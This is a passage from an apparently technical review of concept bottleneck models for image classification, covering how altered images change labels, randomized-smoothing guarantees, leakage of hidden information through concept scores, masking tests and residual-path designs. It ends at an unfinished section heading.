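If the scores explain the output, labels should change more often when the scores move further. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, provide the most relevant data. They added a layer of named concepts to an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. They could then alter a picture either by adding noise to the random numbers or by flipping a chosen number of concepts inside the generator and regenerating the picture.

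They then gave the original and altered pictures to two classifiers built on the same image network, one ordinary and one with a concept bottleneck added after training. They kept only pictures on which the classifiers agreed before the alteration, and repeated each test on five random sets of 200. For birds, the generator had 15 of the CUB concepts. The table shows the averages, sorted by the straight-line distance between the bottleneck's concept scores before and after the alteration.

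| Alteration (CUB) | Generator concepts flipped | Movement of concept scores | Labels changed, CBM | Labels changed, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 31.4% | 27.1% |
| Noise, 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 46.6% | 42.2% |
| 1 concept | 1 | 1.87 | 45.0% | 42.7% |
| 2 concepts | 2 | 2.57 | 60.9% | 58.4% |
| Noise, 0.3 | 2.14 | 3.26 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| 5 concepts | 5 | 3.61 | 80.1% | 77.7% |
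| Noise, 0.5 | 3.15 | 4.08 | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| 10 concepts | 10 | 4.46 | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| Noise, 0.8 | 4.10 | 4.84 | 93.2% | 92.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that how far the scores move explains label changes better than the number of flipped concepts does. The table supports this conclusion: the strongest noise flipped about four concepts on average and changed 93.2% of the CBM's labels, while flipping ten concepts outright changed 90.4%. They report no correlation coefficient, but across the table's nine rows, the rank correlation with the CBM's label changes is 0.98 for score movement and 0.90 for flipped concepts.

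This experiment supports the defense less than it first appears to. It flips the concepts in the generator, which represent what the picture really shows, and not the CBM's own rounded predictions, so it does not compare the scores with the list that a user would read. The figures are also averages over many pictures, so they don't show whether the pictures whose scores moved furthest were the ones whose labels changed.

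The last column gives a stronger reason to doubt that the concept scores explain the output. The ordinary network has no concept scores, yet its label changes rise with every row, just as the movement of the CBM's scores does. Most likely, both classifiers rely on the same underlying image network, and the movement of the scores mostly reflects how much that network's representation of the picture changed. The scores' movement could therefore track label changes very closely without causing them.

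The results were very different on RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 images whose ten classes, such as cats and trucks, are easy to tell apart. The strongest noise changed only 0.02% of the CBM's labels. Flipping five of the 18 concepts changed 0.73% of them, and flipping ten changed 6.1%.

A further experiment suggests that the distance between classes matters more than the behavior of the concepts. Zhang and colleagues used a different image network and added ten new classes to RIVAL-10, but kept the same 18 concepts. Under the strongest noise, the CBM changed 0.01% of its labels with the original classes, 0.51% when the new classes were unlike the old ones, and 11.5% when they were similar. The concept scores moved by similar amounts in all three cases (2.2, 2.6 and 2.9). The boundary argument predicts this, since similar classes leave less room between an image and the nearest boundary.

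Zhang and colleagues also looked for guarantees, using a technique called randomized smoothing. It replaces a classifier's decision with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input, in their case 1,000. If the winning label is far enough ahead, a theorem guarantees that no alteration below a certain size can change the winner, even one that an attacker designs. For random noise with standard deviation σ, that size is

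R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13. In practice the shares are estimates, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

With σ = 0.3, the average guaranteed size for the CBM was 0.12 on the birds and 0.74 on RIVAL-10. The same technique can guarantee that a label stays the same when up to a certain number of concepts are flipped. When each concept in each copy had a 20% chance of being flipped, that number averaged 3.1 on RIVAL-10 and 0.002 on the birds, so almost no bird label was guaranteed to stay the same after even one flip.

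That last figure doesn't necessarily count against the explanations, because a bird classifier that uses its concepts should change its label when some of them change. The guarantees also apply to the vote, not to the original CBM, and none of them require the rounded list to stay the same. A guarantee against noise rules out an attack like Opsahl and Antun's within its radius, but only for changes that the generator can produce.

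Zhang and colleagues point out that real photographs may behave differently from generated ones, and that CBMs trained from start to finish may behave differently from bottlenecks added later. The bird results need particular caution because even the weakest noise changed 31% of labels, so many of the generated birds were probably close to a decision boundary before any noise was added.

### When the list changes and the label does not

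Rounding can also mislead in the opposite direction. The attacks in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* alter an image to change its list of concepts but not its label. On the bird images, an attack designed to erase one detected concept at a time succeeded for 66% of concepts in jointly trained CBMs and 56% in sequentially trained ones. An ordinary adversarial attack, which ignores the concepts, succeeded for 1%.

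A stronger version removed and added concepts at once, which reduced the overlap between the old and new concept lists to 0.20 for the joint bird models. Overlap here is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either. For example, two lists of 30 concepts that share ten have an overlap of 0.20.

These results do not violate consistency, which concerns only images with the same explanation. The label predictor did compute the same label from the new scores. The error is in the encoder, whose scores describe a different bird although the picture looks the same. The scores are then wrong about the image, but they can still accurately show what the label predictor received.

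Some of the changes may also be smaller than they look. For the birds, the erasure attack counts as a success once a score falls below 0.5, however slightly. With the original raven formula, scores of 0.90 for the bill and 0.52 for the tail produce the list "thick bill, wedge-shaped tail" and a 90% probability of "raven". With scores of 0.95 and 0.48, the tail disappears from the list and the probability rises to 91%. The tail score still contributes almost as much to the prediction as before, but a user who sees the concept vanish without any effect on the label might conclude that the model ignores tails.

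The practical harm also differs, because Opsahl and Antun's images mislead a user about what the model will do, while these may lead a user to trust a correct label and act on a false concept. The paper's example is a knee x-ray altered so that the model predicts severe bone spurs while its overall grade for arthritis stays the same, which could lead to treatment for a problem the patient doesn't have. For joint models, training on deliberately altered images cut the success rate of the erasure attack from 66% to 32% on birds and from 62% to 5% on knee x-rays.

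### Engineered and ordinary images

The remaining argument is that an attack's success rate does not measure consistency in normal use. This follows from the definition of consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues showed how much the choice of inputs can matter. They split the people in their income data into two groups with different shares of high earners and compared four explanation methods. A method that gives if-then rules had the highest consistency in one group (0.93), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.89). Since changing the mix of people can reorder the methods, images selected by an attack can't be treated as representative of ordinary ones.

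The line between engineered and ordinary inputs is less clear when someone has tampered with the model. Baniecki and Biecek retrained prototype-based networks so that a small patch in the corner of a medical image would reverse the diagnosis while keeping the explanation close to the original. In their most successful attack, on a skin lesion classifier, the patch changed 91% of predictions, and accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.1 percentage points. They note that medical images already contain accidental marks that coincide with a diagnosis and could act as natural triggers. They leave open whether the attack would work on a CBM. If it did, the model would fail as often as the trigger appeared, which could be often for some triggers.

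No published study appears to have measured how consistent CBMs are on ordinary photographs. This is surprising, because the measurement needs no attack or new data. A researcher could run a trained CBM on the CUB test set, group the photographs by their rounded lists, and count how often photographs in the same group get the same label.

The main difficulty is the number of possible lists. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator compares each input with the others that share its explanation, and gives a score of zero to any input whose explanation is unique. On a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations and a true consistency of 1, it needed 4,300 records to reach an estimate of 0.9. The CUB test set has nearly 6,000 photographs. If a CBM predicted every concept correctly, these would fall into 200 groups of about 30, which is plenty. With three or four errors per photograph, many lists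 might occur only once. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest treating sufficiently similar explanations as the same, which for a CBM could mean lists that differ in up to two or three concepts.

At least on CUB, a high consistency would not rule out that the model recognizes the species first and then outputs that species' list of concepts. Such a model would have a consistency of 1 on ordinary photographs. Its label predictor would still compute the label from the concepts, but its encoder would have identified the species before producing them.

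## The case that the fault lies in hidden information in the scores

A score named "striped chest" explains a label only if the score reflects stripes. Several researchers argue that concept scores often also contain other information, which the label predictor learns to use. If they are right, a CBM's explanation can fail even when every listed concept is correct and the label follows exactly from the scores, because information other than the named concepts determined the label.

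### How 0.83 can differ from 0.79

Savannah sparrows and song sparrows both have striped chests, so a correct yes or no for "striped chest" can't separate them. But many Savannah sparrows have a yellow mark above the eye. Suppose that this mark makes the encoder slightly more confident, so that Savannah sparrows score about 0.83 for "striped chest" and song sparrows about 0.79. A label predictor can then compute

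t = 200 × (striped chest − 0.81).

The value of t is 4 for the first species and −4 for the second, and the probability of "Savannah" falls from 98% to 2%. A user reads "striped chest: yes" both times, but the predictions differ because of a yellow mark that is not in the explanation. This problem is called leakage, which means that a concept score contains information that helps predict the label or other concepts but is not part of the concept's meaning.

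Joint training can favor hiding information about the label in the concept scores. With the usual logarithmic error, lowering a song sparrow's concept score from 0.83 to 0.79 adds about 0.05 to the concept error. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept error by 0.01 on the bird images, so the change adds only 0.0005 to the training objective. If the same change raises the predicted probability of the correct species from 50% to 98%, the label error falls by about 0.67.

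Margeloiu tested for this effect by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. The task was to grade arthritis from knee x-rays, which have ten clinical concepts. A predictor given the true value of one concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 in the grade, depending on the concept. Joint CBMs with the same single concept had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint CBM with all ten, so the single score must have carried much more information than its own concept. Sequential models, whose encoders learn without the labels, had errors closer to those of the predictors given true concepts. Margeloiu inferred that this training does not push encoders to pick up information about the label.

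### Odd and even digits

Encoders can leak information without that incentive. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits. Half of the remaining digits were odd. Their CBM had to predict whether a digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five".

Both concepts are absent from every image, so their true labels alone allow no better than 50% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the CBM sequentially, yet it classified 69% of the test images correctly.

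A score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, so it can get a higher score even when both scores are far below 0.5. Since nine is odd and zero is even, the difference in scores helps predict the label, odd or even. To check this account, Mahinpei and colleagues found the single direction along which the images vary most. An image's position along it predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy, and the scores for "four" and "five" correlated strongly with that position (−0.72 and −0.67).

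Here, identical concept lists come with different labels without an attacker. If the model predicted "no" for both concepts for every digit and labelled half of the digits odd, its explanations would have a consistency of 0.5, the lowest possible value with one list and two labels.

A second experiment shows how much information beyond the concepts an encoder can pass to the label predictor. Each data point had two features and belonged to one of three concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, and the encoder picked the right concept 87.0% of the time. Yet the complete CBM got 95.9% of labels right, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly. Plots of the scores showed that the encoder had only mildly distorted the original layout of the points, so the label predictor could draw almost the same boundary as in the original features. When the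 researchers restricted the scores to the range from 0 to 1, the layout changed more and accuracy dropped to 89.5%. The concepts were still as relevant to the label as before, so a CBM's accuracy is poor evidence that its concepts matter.

Mahinpei and colleagues then tried meaningless concepts. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept as whether an image lies on one particular side of a plane. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with images of 0, 1, 6 and 7.

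| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The scores always did better than the yes-or-no values, and their advantage grew with the number of concepts. But a hundred meaningless yes-or-no values also reached 78% accuracy, because together they distinguish images fairly well. Rounding therefore removes the information hidden in small differences, such as 0.79 versus 0.83, but doesn't guarantee that the label depends on anything a person would recognize as a reason. With few concepts, rounding can be enough to prevent accurate predictions from meaningless concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy with soft scores but close to 50% with rounded ones on two artificial datasets whose concepts were uninformative by design.

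### A formal definition

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the correct label, c is the set of true yes-or-no concepts, and ĉ ("c-hat") is the set of concept scores. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the true concepts, and H(y | ĉ, c) is what remains for someone who also knows the scores. The difference, I(y; ĉ | c), is the information about the label that the scores add beyond what the true concepts give.

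In the digit experiment, the true concepts are always the same, so H(y | c) is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. To predict the label with 69% accuracy, the scores must remove at least 0.11 bits of that uncertainty.

The same paper estimates leakage with decision trees, which sort examples into groups by a series of questions. The first tree's questions can use only yes-or-no concepts. The method then checks whether a question about a score can split any of the final groups further. For example, a final group might contain 100 striped sparrows, 50 from each of two species. Asking whether the "striped chest" score is above 0.81 might divide it into two groups of 50, each with 45 birds of one species and five of the other. Uncertainty about the species drops from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the leakage in this group is 0.53 bits.

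By this definition, leakage is always zero for the CUB bird images, whatever the scores contain, because the true concepts determine the species and H(y | c) is therefore zero. Even a model that encoded the species in the third decimal of its "red wing" score would have no leakage. Letting c stand for the model's own rounded predictions would avoid this problem and would measure what someone who reads only the list is missing. Another solution is to examine the concepts one at a time.

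### Leakage about the label and between concepts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, take the second route. Their concepts-task leakage score compares what concept i's score reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

I(ĉᵢ; y) measures, in bits, how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the label. If the true value of "red wing" removes 5% of the uncertainty about the species and its score removes 20%, the leakage is the difference, 0.15. This difference is then averaged over all concepts.

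Their interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. It is positive if two concept scores share more information than the two true concepts do. For example, the score for "striped chest" might also reflect the shape of the bill. This overlap can improve accuracy, because the label predictor can still recover information about the bill when the encoder gets the bill concept wrong. But it makes the explanation harder to trust, because the "striped chest" score may change for reasons unrelated to the chest.

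The two kinds are not fully separate. In Parisini and colleagues' simplest example, the label is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present, so a score for the first concept that also reflects the second reveals more about the label. They trained a soft CBM on this task, weighting concept and label errors equally. With its scores rounded at 0.5, its concept predictions were about as accurate as a hard CBM's. Before rounding, its scores for the first concept also varied with the label and the second concept.

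To validate the measures, the researchers trained many CBMs on eight datasets and tested each model's accuracy after replacing its concept scores with the true concepts. Models with more concepts-task leakage tended to lose more accuracy, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84 (0.72 on CUB). Interconcept leakage correlated somewhat less strongly with the loss on most datasets. For hard CBMs, both leakage measures stayed close to zero.

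### What causes leakage

One cause of leakage is a low weight on the concept error during training, as in the sparrow example. Raising the weight reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that it levels off above zero, and that a very high weight can interfere with learning the label. Another cause is a score format that can hold more information than the concept needs. A yes-or-no concept needs only one bit, but a score can take many values. Logits leaked more than scores between 0 and 1.

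A third cause is a label predictor that is too simple. Many CBMs use a weighted sum because people can read the weights. If the true relation between concepts and label is not a weighted sum, training can compensate by building the missing relation into the scores, which makes them harder to interpret. When Parisini and colleagues changed the label so that it was not a weighted sum of the concepts, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons.

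The most important cause of hidden information here is probably an incomplete concept set, one that lacks some of the information needed to determine the label. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. Training can push clues about the spread into the score for tumor grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also overwrites those clues, so the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade. When the researchers removed a large share of the concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

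Mahinpei and colleagues isolated this cause in a small experiment. Three independent concepts are each present half of the time, and the label is "yes" if at least two are present. A CBM with only the first two concepts can determine the label when they agree, which happens half of the time, and otherwise has to guess, so its accuracy should be 75%. Joint CBMs with only these two concepts exceeded 90% for several choices of the concept weight, and both concept scores contained information about the third concept.

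Here, as in ConceptShapes, a model can be right only if it sometimes gives different labels to inputs with the same list of concepts. This is one reason to think leakage can be benign, as Espinosa Zarlenga argues.

### Which parts of the image affect a score

If a score for "leg color" carried only information about leg color, it would presumably depend on the legs. Margeloiu tested this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output. In joint and independent CBMs trained on CUB, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" did not highlight the legs. Both models had predicted the concept correctly for every example photograph.

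*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found the same kind of mismatch, as concepts with similar scores often had similar maps even when they referred to different parts of the bird. For a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, one joint model predicted that the bill was shorter than the head without relying on a view of the bill.

Saliency maps are not very reliable evidence, and Margeloiu suspects that existing methods may be unsuited to CBMs. Covering part of the image is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the body part that a concept refers to or an unrelated part, and measured how much the concept's score changed. On CUB, it changed by 0.113 on average when they covered the relevant part and by 0.107 when they covered an unrelated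 one. In one photograph, covering the tail did not change the predicted tail color. They conclude that the model predicts tail color from the head and body.

CUB's species-level labels could account for much of this, because they let a model predict the tail's features from the head. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns against concluding that CBMs cannot use the right parts of an image before they have been tested on datasets that label concepts image by image. Raman and colleagues' results on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls, suggest that the warning is justified. Covering the relevant object changed the scores by 0.144, compared with 0.095 for covering another object, a clearer difference than for the birds.

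Better labels may not solve the problem. Raman and colleagues also generated images of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position was unrelated to the shapes elsewhere. Their encoders learned every concept perfectly. Covering an unrelated shape changed the scores of a seven-layer encoder by only 0.05, compared with 0.50 for covering the relevant one. But an adversarial algorithm could change the seven-layer encoders' scores by more than 0.9 on average by altering only the image outside the relevant shape. The main version of this test puts no limit on the size of the changes, so it is better evidence of what can affect a score than of what normally does.

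Raman and colleagues stress that using the wrong part of an image differs from leakage. An encoder could infer tail color from the head and still output exactly 1 or 0, so its score would carry nothing beyond the tail color. An encoder that used only the tail could still leak, for instance by encoding the tail's shape in its color score. The masking results show that CBMs can easily access information from other body parts, but they don't show how much of it the label predictor uses.

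### Where the hidden information is

In informal experiments on CUB, the scores of joint and sequential models differed most for concepts that are absent (or present) in nearly every photograph, which suggests that leaked information collects in concepts that rarely vary. The strength of the pattern varied considerably from model to model, but it has a plausible explanation. The score of a rare concept is almost always near zero, which leaves room for small changes to carry other information. Raising the score from 0.01 to 0.03 barely affects the concept error, and the displayed answer remains "no". Yet the logit rises by 1.1, about 14 times as much as when a score goes from 0.50 to 0.52. Users also have little reason to look for the cause of a label among concepts shown as absent.

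In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) also found leakage concentrated in a few concepts. To compute their measure, LEAK, they rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, from weakest to strongest. For the first concept, then the first two, and so on, they train one simple classifier on the true values and another on the model's scores. If the classifier trained on the scores does better, the difference counts as leakage. LEAK is the average leakage across these sets of concepts divided by the largest possible average, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

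Debole and colleagues applied it to ordinary CBMs and to label-free CBMs, which learn their concepts from CLIP instead of from human concept annotations. CLIP is a network that rates how well a text fits an image.

| Dataset | Ordinary CBM | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d (computer-generated objects) | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

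The task on CelebA was to predict a person's gender from 39 other attributes. In the ordinary CBM, "bald" and "big lips" contributed most of the leakage. The scores remained more informative than the true values even when the classifiers used all 39 concepts, so the scores must have contained information from outside the concept set.

The label-free CBM's low LEAK on birds is misleading. LEAK measures whether the scores contain more information about the label than the true concepts do, and on CUB the true concepts already determine the species. Scores that contain the wrong kind of information can therefore still have a LEAK of zero, as long as there isn't too much of it. This may well have happened here, since the label-free CBM was almost as good at naming species as the ordinary one (0.68 against 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1), although its concepts were far less accurate (0.25 against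 0.91).

### Training on shuffled concepts

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 2026) reports a more drastic test. Park shuffled the concept annotations among the training images, so that a picture of a truck might get the concepts of an apple, and then retrained each model. Concepts that usually occur together still did, but they were no longer related to the image or its label. A model whose predictions depend on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing.

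The models were tested on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with concepts that belonged to the wrong images and were therefore meaningless. Guessing is right 1% of the time, and the hard CBM scored 1.0%. A stochastic CBM, which models the correlations between concepts, reached 5.0%. The label-free CBM, with 892 concepts, reached 65.3%, slightly more than the 64.8% it reached when its concepts belonged to the right images.

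The explanation is probably the same as for Mahinpei and colleagues' random planes. The label-free CBM computes its scores from an image network that already represents the differences between classes. Several hundred scores, even arbitrary ones, preserve most of that representation, so the label predictor can learn the classes from them.

Park had to switch off a safeguard to run this test, because a label-free CBM normally discards concepts it cannot learn and would have discarded them all with shuffled annotations. The 65.3% therefore shows how much label information can pass through the scores without meaningful concepts, rather than how much a normally trained model uses. Park's second test is more informative about normally trained models. It replaces their scores with values that stand for the correct concepts. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the label-free CBM's accuracy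 fell from 86.7% to 77.8% when Park replaced 50 of its 143 concepts, while the hard CBM's rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. The "correct" concepts also came from CLIP and may be wrong for some images, but this applies equally to both models.

### When similar scores hide the difference

Leakage undermines the argument that users could simply read the scores instead of the list. Two sets of scores can look alike and differ in exactly the part that decides the label. Take two concepts that usually occur together, "striped chest" (a) and "striped sides" (b), and a label predictor that has learned to use the small difference between them:

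t = 200 × (a − b).

| Photograph | Striped chest | Striped sides | t | Probability of "Savannah" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.95 | 0.93 | 4 | 98% |
| E | 0.70 | 0.68 | 4 | 98% |
| F | 0.70 | 0.72 | −4 | 2% |

The model gives D and E the same label and F a different one, even though E's scores are closer to F's than to D's. So the distance between two sets of scores is a poor guide to whether they amount to the same explanation. A gap of 0.04 can matter more than one of 0.25, and a user cannot tell which gaps matter without studying the label predictor. Even then, the user would not learn from the formula what the difference between a and b stands for.

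If a user intervenes by setting both scores to 1, confirming both kinds of stripes, t is 0 and the probability of "Savannah" is 50%, because the label never depended on the stripes.

### Different labels without leakage, and leakage without different labels

Two images can have the same list and different labels without any leakage. Suppose that a raven's bill is slightly out of focus, so the score for "thick bill" falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the label changes to "crow". If photographs of ravens and crows are equally likely to be blurred, the lower score reflects only how clearly the bill is visible and contains no hidden information about the species. The label changes because the model gives a relevant concept a lower score, as it should when the bill is blurred.

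Opsahl and Antun's attack cannot distinguish this case from leakage. The accuracy their bird model lost when its concept scores were rounded cannot either, because rounding removes real uncertainty about the concepts as well as leaked information.

A model can also leak and still pass a test of consistency. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of CBMs that were equally accurate but leaked to different degrees. One pair learned to classify computer-generated objects, with weights of 0.1 and 0.01 on the concept error. Both models predicted practically every concept and label correctly. Since the true concepts determine the label in this dataset, images with the same predicted concepts almost always got the same label, and both models would have passed a consistency test on ordinary images. But when the researchers replaced all the scores with the true concepts, the model with the 0.1 weight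 stayed at 100% accuracy, while the model with the 0.01 weight fell to about 33%. The second model's label predictor depended on something in the scores besides the concepts.

Researchers could use pairs like this to measure how much leakage contributes to Opsahl and Antun's result. If hidden information is the main reason that labels change while lists stay the same, their attack should succeed much more often on the leaky model than on its equally accurate counterpart. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

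## The case that extra information can be harmless

Suppose a model has to sort 100 bird photographs by species, and its only concept is "striped chest". The photographs show 30 Savannah sparrows and 20 song sparrows, which have stripes, and 40 crows and 10 ravens, which don't. If the label predictor receives only a correct yes or no, it can do no better than output "Savannah sparrow" for every striped bird and "crow" for every other bird. That gets 70 photographs right, so any model that does better must use something besides stripes.

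The same limit applies to every incomplete concept set. If a label predictor works only from a list of concepts c, its accuracy cannot exceed

Σ P(c) × max P(y | c).

The sum runs over all possible lists, P(c) is the share of images with list c, and max P(y | c) is the share of those images that have the most common label. In the example, the sum is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70.

A model can exceed this ceiling only by giving different labels to images with the same list, which lowers its consistency. If it labeled all 100 photographs correctly, its consistency would be 0.52 for the striped birds (0.6² + 0.4²) and 0.68 for the others, or 0.60 on average. A model that always chose the more common species in each group would have a perfect consistency of 1, but it would mislabel every song sparrow and every raven. Espinosa Zarlenga's defense of leakage starts from this conflict between accuracy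 and consistency.

### What missing concepts cost

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are normal outside benchmarks. Annotating every training image with many concepts is expensive, and it is hard to tell in advance which concepts a task will need. Researchers can have a pretrained model supply the concepts instead, but the resulting CBMs still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that these concept sets are also incomplete.

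Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how removing concepts from two complete sets affected accuracy. They kept 22 of the 112 CUB concepts and 9 of the 85 in Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table shows how often each model chose the right label.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
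|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The first row is an estimate of the ceiling. If all 200 bird species were equally common, the ceiling would be the number of different lists divided by 200, so 84.9% corresponds to about 170 different lists. Even 22 concepts separate most of the species.

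With nine concepts on AwA2, the models in the last two rows were both about 15 percentage points more accurate than the true concepts allow, so they must have used information outside the named concepts.

The bird results are less clear-cut. A hard CBM that predicted its 22 concepts perfectly would have reached 84.9%, well above any of the models. The actual hard CBM reached 47.9%, so wrong concepts lowered its accuracy more than missing ones did. Having fewer concepts probably also makes each error more harmful. With 112 concepts, two species usually differ on many of them, so the label predictor can still identify the right species after a few errors, whereas with 22, a single error may make one species' list match another's.

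### Adding a residual path

A residual path carries information to the label predictor without passing it through the named concepts. The simplest design, the hybrid CBM, places some unnamed units next to the concept scores. In the example with 100 birds, one such unit would be enough to determine the species when combined with "striped chest". It could be 0 for Savannah sparrows and crows and 1 for song sparrows and ravens.

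Ordinary training does not guarantee this division of labor. The unnamed units could instead encode the species directly. The label predictor could then ignore "striped chest" even if the encoder detected stripes perfectly, and the user would read an accurate list of concepts that had no effect on the predicted label.

When Marcou and colleagues trained their 22-concept bird model with 500 residual variables and no special precautions, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones left its accuracy almost unchanged. With 20 residual variables, the same corrections did affect accuracy. Anyone who defends residual paths therefore needs a way to tell useful ones from those that make the concepts irrelevant.

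### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's answer is "benign leakage", which has to meet two conditions. For a hybrid CBM, they are:

- Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)
- Localization: I(y; ĉᵢ | r, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

Here y is the label, x the image, c the true concepts, ĉ the concept scores and r the residual. The subscript −i means "all except concept i". Sufficiency means that the true concepts and the residual together contain all the information the image has about the label. Localization means that each concept score adds as much information about the label as the corresponding true concept would, given the residual and the other scores.

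In the example, a person who knows only whether a bird has stripes still has an average of 0.85 bits of uncertainty about its species. A unit that separates the two species in each pair removes all of that uncertainty, so the residual is sufficient. The true value of "striped chest" carries 1 bit of information because it splits the photographs in half. The score for stripes still adds 0.97 bits once the residual unit is known, so localization holds almost exactly. A residual that encoded the species by itself would also be sufficient, but it would fail localization because the score for stripes would add nothing.

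Both conditions describe what the encoder produces, but they don't force the label predictor to use it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that no property of the encoder alone can guarantee useful interventions. The proposed remedy adds a term to the training objective. During training, the model replaces all its concept scores with the true values, leaves the residual unchanged, and computes the label again. The added term, called the fully corrected loss, is the error of this second label.

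The connection to sufficiency takes one line. With the usual logarithmic error, the lowest fully corrected loss that any label predictor can reach is

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c).

Training cannot change H(y | c), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known. It can reduce the loss only by increasing I(y; r | c), the information about the label that the residual adds to the concepts. The proof assumes that correcting a concept changes only that concept's part of the representation, and that the label predictor is flexible enough to use whatever information it receives.

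No such argument exists for localization, which is hard to optimize directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it arises anyway because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the true value for "striped chest" always arrives in the same place during training, using it there is simpler than working it out again from the image and storing it in the residual.

One experiment supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary bird classifier, picked 22 neurons near its output, and trained it with the fully corrected loss as if those neurons were concepts. The training did not reward the neurons for predicting concepts, but their average AUC for the matching concepts was 81%. (AUC is the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher value than an image without it, so guessing gives 50%.) Correcting these neurons also improved the label predictions. These results make the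 hypothesis plausible, but they don't yet show that localization holds as defined.

### The test with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment compared two models on CUB, using seven of its 28 concept groups (22 concepts). One was an independently trained CBM, chosen because it leaks very little. The other was a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed units, trained with the fully corrected loss.

The hybrid model identified 73.3% of the birds and the independent model 47.6%. Their concept predictions were almost equally good, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%, respectively. After several corrections, the hybrid model was also more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected, so the unnamed units must have added information.

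Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the two label predictors used the concepts in the same way. Both were weighted sums, so their five inputs with the largest weights can be compared for each species. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.31 of these five inputs. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. For a hybrid model trained without the fully corrected loss, the overlap was 2.01.

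This result is striking because the hybrid model had 522 inputs and nearly always gave its largest weights to named concepts. However, an input's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight. The concept scores lie between 0 and 1, while the unnamed units have no fixed range. A weight of 5 on a concept score of 1 adds 5 points to a species' total, while a weight of 0.5 on an unnamed unit with a value of 20 adds 10. Five hundred small contributions can also add up. The overlap shows that the two models rank the concepts similarly, but not how often the unnamed units determine the label.

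The two models detected concepts about equally well, but the hybrid model classified 26 more birds correctly out of every 100. This gap suggests that the extra information often determines the hybrid model's output.

### What interventions can show

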